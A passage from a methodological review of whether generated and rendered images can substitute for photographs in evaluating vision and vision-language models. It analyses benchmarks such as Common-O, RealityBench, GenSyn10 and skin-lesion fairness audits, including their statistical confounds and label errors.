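In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-32B was asked where chess is the most popular sport played without a ball. It answered North Korea when the question used the word "chess", but gave the correct answer, Greece, when a generated image replaced the word, although a chessboard looks much the same everywhere. With four options, this one result could be luck, but average accuracy across the 12 models in the full benchmark is also higher with images, at 70% compared with 52% when the question names the object. Tan and colleagues think the images probably supply extra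 cultural cues.

Local cues make generated images easier, while drawing errors make them harder, so a drop near zero could result from two larger effects cancelling out. The annotators may also have chosen photographs with plenty of local cues, which would make the comparison fairer. Generating the 100 images again without the country in the prompt would show how much the cues matter.

BLEnD-Vis provides only limited evidence about rare subjects. Many of its foods and festivals are probably scarce in training data, but 100 facts come to about six per region, too few to tell whether the generator depicts Assam as reliably as the United States. Tan and colleagues show three rejected images, of Iran, Ethiopia and Azerbaijan. Annotators rejected two of them because they were too generic to identify the place.

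On the generated images, the 12 models average 82% for China and 53% for Algeria. The gap is slightly wider, at 31 points, when the models get the same questions as text only, so poor images of Algeria are unlikely to be its main cause.

### Toy ducks on green marble

In *What's in Common?*, Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) found that the synthetic scenes in Common-O, a benchmark from Meta, were generally harder for models than its photographs. They made the scenes with the game engine Unreal Engine 5.4 and digital copies of real objects, so the result concerns rendered images, not images from text-to-image models. Each of about 10,500 questions shows two pictures and asks which objects appear in both. Photographs make up 45% of the examples and rendered scenes 55%. The best of 13 models answered 35% of the questions correctly.

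An answer counts only if the whole list of shared objects is right, which magnifies small differences in accuracy per object. For example, a model that judges each of seven objects correctly 90% of the time on photographs and 85% on rendered scenes, with independent errors, would get the whole list right 48% of the time on photographs and 32% on rendered scenes, a gap of 16 percentage points instead of 5.

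The gap between sources was smaller for weaker models, but this doesn't mean that they handle synthetic images better, because low accuracy limits the size of the gap. PerceptionLM 3B answered 1% of all questions correctly. If all its correct answers had been on photographs, its accuracy would have been 2.3% on photographs and zero on rendered scenes, the largest gap possible. A change of source that halves the odds of a correct answer lowers a strong model's accuracy from 60% to 43%, but a weak model's only from 2% to 1%.

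Ross and colleagues offer two explanations for why the rendered scenes are harder. One is that their content is more unusual, with backgrounds such as green marble and aluminium. The program also rescaled objects to keep them from overlapping, which left a rubber duck as large as a remote control. The other explanation is that rendered images may differ from what the models saw in training. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the rendered scenes differ from the photographs in background, scale and rendering at once. The objects seem to differ too. The photographs appear to include whisks, graters and coloured pots, while the rendered scenes show vases, volleyballs and toy ducks, with labels as vague as "kitchenware".

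Ross and colleagues also asked the models whether a single object was present in a single picture, and the models were right 65% to 85% of the time. They report these results only for both image sources combined. Splitting them by source would show, without any new images, whether the models have trouble recognising the rendered objects at all. A better test would be to photograph the strange arrangements, much as Arnould and colleagues rebuilt rendered chess scenes with real pieces.

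Without it, Common-O provides little evidence about whether unusual scenes cause failures on photographs, even though its rendered scenes are unusual. A harder version with 8 to 16 objects per scene, on which no model scored above about 1%, also provides little evidence because it has no photographs.

### Streets in Montreal

*Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (Mushkani, 2025) and its revised version, *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (Mushkani, 2026), report the same experiment on how models describe city streets. The experiment used 50 photographs of Montreal and 50 street scenes generated with SDXL. Twelve residents and seven models described the images along 30 dimensions, from seating and vegetation to overall impression. The score measures the models' agreement with the residents, from 0 to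 1.

All seven models agreed with people slightly less on the generated scenes than on the real ones, but their ranking did not change. Overall scores ranged from 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.31 for Claude Sonnet.

This design avoids the usual label errors because the residents described what each image showed. If the generator left out a bench that the prompt asked for, a model wasn't marked wrong for leaving it out too. But the residents filled in only 230 forms for 100 images, between one and three per image, so some reference answers come from a single person. If people also disagreed more about the generated scenes, the models' scores on those scenes would fall even if the models made no more mistakes. Mushkani found that models agree better with people on dimensions where people agree with one another, but reports human agreement only by dimension, not separately for real and generated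 images.

The two sets also differ in content. Some generated scenes showed idealised plazas with plenty of seating, while the photographs included typical residential streets, so the small drop can't be attributed to the generator. Both sets show fairly ordinary places. The 2025 version describes the drop as encouraging for the use of synthetic data, while the 2026 version gives it as a reason to report scores separately for each source.

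The unchanged order of seven models is more impressive, since it would happen by chance only once in 5,040 times. But it may partly reflect the models' answering habits rather than how well they interpret images. The prompt told them to write "Not applicable" when evidence was unclear, and for overall impression, several gave that answer much more often than people did. The scoring gives no credit for it, so a model that uses it often loses points on both photographs and generated scenes.

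### Matched questions, different objects

Perrault, Takiar and colleagues (2026) report a larger test of rankings in *RealityBench*. They rendered solar installations and damaged cars in Blender, also collected photographs for three of their questions, and ran 22 models on both the renders and the photographs.

| Question | Photographs |
|---|---|
| What does the tape measure read? | 84, with 133 readings |
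| Which side of the car is shown? | 117 |
| How severe is the damage? | 63 |

The rank correlations between sources ranged from 0.63 for damage severity to 0.79. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, about 72% to 80% of model pairs fall in the same order on renderings as on photographs. With 22 models, the 95% interval around 0.63 runs from about 0.3 to 0.8. The models range from small ones that can run on a phone to the largest commercial systems, so much of the agreement probably comes from differences between models that were obvious beforehand. The three questions also had the same order of difficulty in both sources, with the tape measure hardest and the side of the car easiest.

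Error rates are not comparable between these sources because the images differ more than the questions do. The rendered images show tape measures against solar panels, while the photographs show them against monitors, tables and a car battery. On photographs of cars, a model got credit for naming any visible side, so a picture of a corner had two right answers. The program graded rendered damage by its surface area, while one of the researchers judged the damage in photographs by eye.

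In *4DCodeBench* (2026), AI agents reconstruct 100 synthetic and 100 real moving scenes. Most models did worse on the real scenes, the reverse of the result in Common-O and the Montreal study, so synthetic images are not harder in general. The test also shows that two models can keep the same order while the gap between them grows. On one measure, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.88 and GPT-6 Astra 0.90 on synthetic scenes, but on real footage they scored 0.78 and 0.85. A buyer who treated the synthetic scores as a tie and chose the cheaper model could have ended up with the one that did clearly worse on real footage.

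Zhi and colleagues had more synthetic images than photographs in their drone test with road debris. To check whether this affected the result, they drew synthetic subsets the same size as the photograph set. The best model stayed the same, but the ranking of all four models matched the ranking on photographs in only 71% of the subsets.

### Rare driving scenes and skin types

Driving companies do keep collections of photographs of rare situations. *CoLT-Drive* (2026) presents images of rare road situations generated by Gemini-3-Pro-Image. People rated 250 of these images and 75 real rare cases without knowing which were real. On a five-point scale, the generated images averaged 4.31 for realism and 4.47 for physical plausibility, compared with 4.58 and 4.63 for the real ones. These ratings are good evidence against obvious drawing faults, but they don't show that driving models make the same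 mistakes on both kinds of image, as ConvNeXt-B's errors on the orange minivans illustrate. Running the models on the 75 real cases would test that directly.

Medical audits face a similar shortage because image collections contain few patients from some groups. In *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on about 500,000 images from a public skin archive. They used it to generate 81,600 melanoma images, 850 for each combination of sex, age group and Fitzpatrick skin type, a scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). They then compared three existing image classifiers on the generated images and on real melanomas from the MILK10k collection. The test has the same paired form, although the classifiers are not vision-language models.

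Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that a classifier detects. The table lists the worst group in each source and the difference in sensitivity between the best and worst groups, in percentage points.

| Classifier | Groups | Gap, generated | Gap, real | Worst, generated | Worst, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGuide | Sex | 1.1 | 6.2 | Women | Women |
| MelaNet | Sex | 1.2 | 8.8 | Women | Women |
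| SkinLesionDensenet | Sex | 9.9 | 15.7 | Men | Men |
| DeepGuide | Age | 11.5 | 9.8 | 30 | 20 |
| MelaNet | Age | 42.9 | 62.8 | 20 | 30 |
| SkinLesionDensenet | Age | 6.8 | 22.2 | 30 | 70 |
| DeepGuide | Skin type | 3.3 | 17.3 | IV | I |
| MelaNet | Skin type | 13.2 | 34.0 | IV | V |
| SkinLesionDensenet | Skin type | 13.1 | 14.8 | IV | I |

Watanabe and colleagues see similar patterns in real and generated images and conclude that generated images help to verify fairness. The direction of the difference between the sexes is the same in both for all three classifiers. However, the skin type with the worst results is never the same, and the gap between skin types is smaller on generated images in eight of the nine rows. An auditor who relied on the generated images would have investigated type IV and missed the skin types that did worst on real images.

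Absolute sensitivity on generated images can also differ greatly from sensitivity on real ones. DeepGuide detected 24% of the real melanomas in men but 6% of the generated ones. Unlike the other two classifiers, it was trained on a different archive from the generator's.

The real gaps are uncertain too. For skin type I, the three classifiers' sensitivities were 12.5%, 68.75% and 31.25%, which would match 2, 11 and 5 detections out of 16 images. Type I is the worst group for two classifiers and the best for the third, as can easily happen with so few images. Comparing the best group with the worst also exaggerates the gap when groups are small. This effect is minor in the generated set, which has 13,600 images per skin type, so some of the generated gaps may be smaller only because they contain less noise. The gaps between men and women are based on larger groups. The published rates are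 consistent with 284 men and 166 women, and with groups of that size only SkinLesionDensenet's gap would be clearly different from zero.

All three classifiers do worst on type IV skin in the generated images, but none does worst on it in the real images. Noise in the real data cannot explain the generated result. The more likely cause is something in how the generator renders melanomas when prompted for type IV skin, which dermatologists could check by looking at a sample of the generated images.

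The generator also did not make skin steadily darker from type I to type VI. Watanabe and colleagues point out that lighting and cameras affect how dark skin looks in real images too. But an image generated for type V that could pass for type II tests the classifier on light skin, so it would not reveal a weakness on dark skin.

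## How generated images differ from photographs

Each generator's images differ from real images in their own ways. The skin-lesion generator, for example, failed to make skin steadily darker from type I to type VI. Some of these differences raise a classifier's measured error rate, and others lower it. Researchers have measured several of these differences directly.

### Less variety from newer generators

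In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes with each of 13 open text-to-image models, using only the class name as the prompt. They trained a ResNet-50 on each generator's images, then tested it on ImageNet photographs and on new images from the same generator. The table shows accuracy in per cent for six of the generators. A ResNet-50 trained on the same number of photographs scored 73.0% on photographs.

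| Generator | Released | Photographs | Images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5 | 83.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2024 | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9 | 97.9 |

The scores in the photographs column decline unevenly, but networks trained on the oldest generator's images score highest and those trained on the newest generator's images score lowest. The networks did learn their task, since they score well on images from the generator they were trained on.

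Adamkiewicz and colleagues mainly blame a loss of variety. Given a short prompt, newer generators keep producing the same few kinds of attractive picture, often with the object clear and centred on a blurred or plain background. The team measured this by marking out a neighbourhood of similar images around each photograph. Density counts how many generated images fall inside these neighbourhoods, and coverage is the share of photographs with at least one generated image nearby. Many of the poor training sets had high density and low coverage, so their images clustered around a small part of the set of photographs. A few, including SDXL's, were low on both, which suggests that their images had moved away from photographs altogether.

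The team then replaced the class-name prompts with two- or three-sentence descriptions that a language model had written from real photographs. Coverage rose, density fell, and the trained classifiers did better on photographs. The generators had not changed, so short prompts must be part of the problem.

Generated images also vary less than photographs on other measures. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) uses an entropy score to measure how much images vary when the caption is fixed. With 20,000 samples, real photographs score 40.5, SDXL images 30.3 and PixArt-Σ images 25.3. The gap widens as the sample grows because additional photographs add new kinds of scene faster than additional generated images do.

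### What narrow training sets imply for testing

These results come from training classifiers on generated images, and they don't carry over directly to testing classifiers on them. A network trained on Qwen-Image's pictures gets 90% of photographs wrong because it has never encountered most of the ways a frog or a bucket can look. A test built from those pictures leaves out most of the same variety, but an ordinary classifier has encountered it in its training photographs. So the 9.9% accuracy doesn't measure how far a Qwen-Image test would misjudge that classifier.

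In a more relevant comparison, Adamkiewicz and colleagues also took a classifier trained on photographs and tested it on each generator's images. When the prompts were class names, the classifier labelled images from newer generators more accurately. This kind of narrowness therefore lowers measured error, which fits the very low failure rates that Wiles and colleagues found on Imagen's ordinary images.

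A generator that draws too narrow a range of images can make the error rate for a single context too high or too low. Suppose photographs of backpacks in snow come in ten equally common kinds, differing in angle, distance and lighting, and a classifier always fails on two of them and never on the rest. Its true error rate is 20%, but a generator that draws only one kind will give an error rate of either 0% or 100%. If the generator chose the kind at random, the average over many such contexts would still be 20%, but the rate for each context would be wrong, and a failure search would flag the ones at 100%. In practice generators favour clear, typical views, so most contexts should appear easier for the classifier than they are, and a few much harder.

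Variety also depends on guidance, the setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. Adamkiewicz and colleagues kept it low, at 2.0, to preserve variety. Testers who set it higher should expect their images to vary even less.

### Texture and hidden traces

Image generators reproduce shapes better than textures. To test the two separately, Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained some networks on depth maps, which keep an object's shape but remove its colour and texture, and others that were limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The performance gap between training on generated images and training on photographs was much narrower for depth maps than for patches. Detailed captions improved the shapes but hardly improved the textures.

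Part of the texture loss comes from compression. Most diffusion models work on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands at the end. Researchers passed real photographs through this compression and decoding without generating anything new, trained a network on the results, and tested it on untouched photographs. With Stable Diffusion 1.5's decoder, accuracy fell only from 73.0% to 70.5%, but it fell from 51.6% to 37.6% when the network could use only fine detail.

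Poor textures should raise the error rate of classifiers that rely on texture, as many ImageNet-trained networks do. But the effect on a test may be small. When Prabhu and colleagues used a diffusion model to copy photographs without editing them, classifiers trained on photographs did almost as well on the copies as on the originals.

Networks can also detect differences that people cannot see. In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024), as in Odunlami and colleagues' experiment, trained networks separate diffusion images from photographs, with over 98% accuracy in most cases. Detecting these differences does not by itself show that they affect a classifier's answers.

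### GenSyn10

In *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) measured variety and classifier accuracy on the same images. They made a synthetic counterpart to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. They generated 20,000 images with each of three models from late 2025 (FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512) and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. A program assembled every prompt from lists of subtypes, scenes, camera angles, lighting and actions, and made a fifth of the prompts hard by adding phrases such as "partially occluded".

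Despite these varied prompts, only 24% of the generated images fell within the region that real CIFAR-10 images occupy, and the generated images covered only 26% of the real ones. Two samples of real photographs would also score below 100% on these measures, so the true shortfall is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest.

All 17 classifiers that Khan and colleagues trained on photographs did worse on the generated images. The table shows the accuracy of five of them, in per cent.

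| Classifier | CIFAR-10 photographs | GenSyn10 |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | 98.8 | 96.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 98.5 | 96.7 |
| ViT-Base/16 | 95.0 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.1 | 86.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 93.7 | 84.7 |

The size of the drop depends heavily on the network's earlier training. Seven networks with ready-made CIFAR-10 weights lost 7.4 to 9.1 points, while nine of the ten first trained on ImageNet's larger photographs lost 1.8 to 4.3. As a result, ViT-Base/16 leads DenseNet-121 by less than one point on photographs but by more than six on generated images. The rank correlation between scores on photographs and scores on generated images is still 0.95 across all 17 networks, mostly because those with ImageNet training do better on both.

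Missing objects probably explain little of this. After further training on GenSyn10's training images, ConvNeXt-Base correctly classified 99.88% of GenSyn10's test images, which would be impossible if the generators often left out the object at random. This check would not reveal consistent mistakes, because a network would learn them. For example, HunyuanImage sometimes drew bulls when prompted for bullfrogs, and a network trained on enough such images would learn to label bulls as frogs. Khan and colleagues found that error by eye and replaced the images.

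The low coverage has been attributed to the generated images having smoother textures than CIFAR-10's noisy photographs. Shrinking the generated images may also contribute, because CIFAR-10's makers may have shrunk their photographs differently. A useful test would be to shrink a new set of large photographs with the same program and run the classifiers on them.

### How often the picture is wrong

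Generators have become much better at following prompts. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge images from eight generators. Some prompts were simple ones from the older GenEval benchmark, which name one or two objects, sometimes with a colour, number or position. Others combined three to ten elements, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", and an image passed only if every element was right.

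| Generator | Simple prompts, % correct | Complex prompts, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 2.5 |
| SDXL | 56.6 | 4.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0 | 14.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 31.0 |

The best scores rose to 96.7% and 35.8% when a language model expanded the prompts first. A prompt for a plate on grass is closer to the simple prompts. Many of the remaining errors concern counting or position, which matter little when testing whether a classifier recognises a plate. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but put them in the right relative position only 60% of the time.

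Image generators get materials wrong more often than colours. For *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts designed to make generators fail, with 25 to 30 for each kind of mistake. Flux gave objects the requested colours in 93% of cases but the requested textures in only 43%. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the figures were 97% and 63%. Generators should do better on ordinary prompts, but tests that call for leather backpacks may still include backpacks that don't look like leather, especially where nobody checks the material.

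These figures suggest that the typical label error used to be a missing object and is now a mistake elsewhere in the scene. Missing objects inflate the measured error rate, but the newer mistakes lower it if they leave out the context being tested.

Ambiguous class names cause another kind of label error, and few published figures show how often it happens. Adamkiewicz and colleagues' class names include "crane", "chest" and "drumstick". ImageNet's drumstick is the kind used to play a drum, but a generator could reasonably draw a chicken leg, and a classifier that correctly recognized it would be marked wrong. Detailed captions remove most of this ambiguity, so some of the improvement they brought in training may come from clearer meaning rather than greater variety.

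Measured rates of label error also depend on who or what checks the images. GenEval's original scoring program uses a detector trained on photographs. It passed 75.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's pictures, while people passed 93.1%, so it must have wrongly rejected at least 17.7% of them. *EPIC* (2026) describes a later audit whose results differed from the program's in every category of prompt, including counting and position. A tester who trusted such a program would attribute the detector's errors to the generator and discard images that the test should keep.

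Kamath and colleagues describe GenEval's automated judge as outdated rather than always unreliable, because its score for Stable Diffusion 2.1 was within three points of the human score. But the scores may have been close only because the judge's errors cancelled out. When GenEval appeared, the judge agreed with people on 83% of images from a mix of sources. If that rate held for Stable Diffusion 2.1, the judge wrongly rejected about 17% of that model's valid images, compared with at least 19% of Gemini's. It may therefore have been nearly as unreliable on valid images from the start.

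### Filtering removes hard photographs too

Bansal and Grover (2023), in *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, had 20 people look for the named object in photographs and generated images from ten ImageNet classes. They found it in 96% of the photographs and 86% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from class labels. These figures are rough because the study used only about ten images of each kind.

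CLIP filtering is the usual remedy. Bansal and Grover applied it to photographs as well as generated images, removing every image whose similarity to "a photo of a [class]" was below 0.3. Vendrow and colleagues used a different threshold and did not check their filter on photographs. In Bansal and Grover's results, filtering raised a ResNeXt-101's accuracy on photographs from 79.3% to 90.8%. This more than halved the error rate even though nearly all the photographs already showed their object, so the filter must have removed many valid but difficult ones. It presumably does the same to generated images, which lowers the measured error rate below the true one.

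### Why studies disagree about difficulty

In *How good are deep models in understanding the generated images?*, Borji (2022) found that image classifiers did far worse on generated images than on photographs. He tested ten ImageNet-trained models on 1,862 DALL·E 2 and Midjourney images in 17 categories, collected from Twitter and Google. The best model scored about 60%, compared with 85.4% on ImageNet photographs. Borji kept only good-quality images that people could recognise, so missing objects cannot be the main reason for the lower score.

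How the images were selected probably matters more. People post striking or funny pictures rather than plain ones. Borji notes that the models often failed on drawings and unusual objects. Accuracy varied widely by category, from nearly perfect for pretzels and tractors to below 40% for kites, turtles, squirrels, sunglasses and helmets.

The models labeled the kites as parachutes, balloons and umbrellas, which suggests that the pictures show toys. In ImageNet, "kite" means the bird of prey and no class covers the toy, so the models had no correct label to choose. Leaving out kites, one of 17 categories, would raise the average by at most about four points, so most of the gap would remain.

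Bansal and Grover also found large drops, on 50,000 Stable Diffusion 1.5 images covering all of ImageNet's classes. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Classifier | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3 | 55.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 88.5 | 66.2 |
| CLIP, further trained on ImageNet | 81.3 | 64.1 |
| CLIP, without further training | 68.3 | 71.9 |

If the human check is accurate, missing objects explain eight or nine points of the drops in the first three rows. Style is another likely cause. Bansal and Grover used 80 prompt templates, some of which ask for sketches or artistic renditions, and classifiers trained on photographs do badly on such images whether a person or a model made them.

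The last two rows test the same kind of network on the same images. CLIP gains 3.6 points on generated images, but a version trained further on ImageNet photographs loses 17.2. Difficulty therefore depends on a model's training as well as on the images. CLIP was trained on a broad mix of web pictures, and Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to process prompts, so the two may represent the appearance of a class in similar ways. This could also help explain why CLIP did so well on ImageNet-D's images before the mining.

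Studies that found generated images easy mostly used plain prompts for photographs of common objects. Such prompts produce the generator's most typical pictures. Elaborate prompts, artistic styles and hand-picked posts give less typical ones.

How much easier generated images can be than photographs also depends on how hard the photographs are. CIFAR-10 classifiers already get about 94% to 99% of photographs right, so the generated images in GenSyn10 could hardly have been much easier. ImageNet photographs include cluttered scenes and similar breeds of dog, and an ordinary network gets a quarter of them wrong, so it can easily do better on clean, centred generated images.

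### Do better-looking generators make better test sets?

Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that generators that scored higher for following prompts produced worse training sets when the prompts were class names. But segmentation networks' results on SDXL images predicted their results in fog and in India better than results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images did, and accuracy on Gemini 2.5 images was far closer to accuracy on photographs than accuracy on Gemini 2.0 images was.

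These results are compatible because the variety in the images came from different sources. In the segmentation study, 500 street layouts from real photographs determined where every car and pole went. In the cultural test, each of the 100 facts had its own prompt. Newer generators are better than older ones at following specific instructions like these, but worse when they are given only a class name and have to supply the angles, distances and backgrounds themselves. One test also measured a ranking while the other measured average accuracy, and neither measured whether the generated images covered the full range of photographs.

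A tester should therefore use a recent generator and specify as much of each image as possible. One way is to caption a few hundred ordinary photographs of backpacks, change only the material or background in each caption, and generate one image from each edited caption. Images generated from the unedited captions would give a baseline with the same variety of angles and distances. This method needs no photographs of the rare context, but it would not fix the generator's errors in texture, which matter most when the test is about leather.
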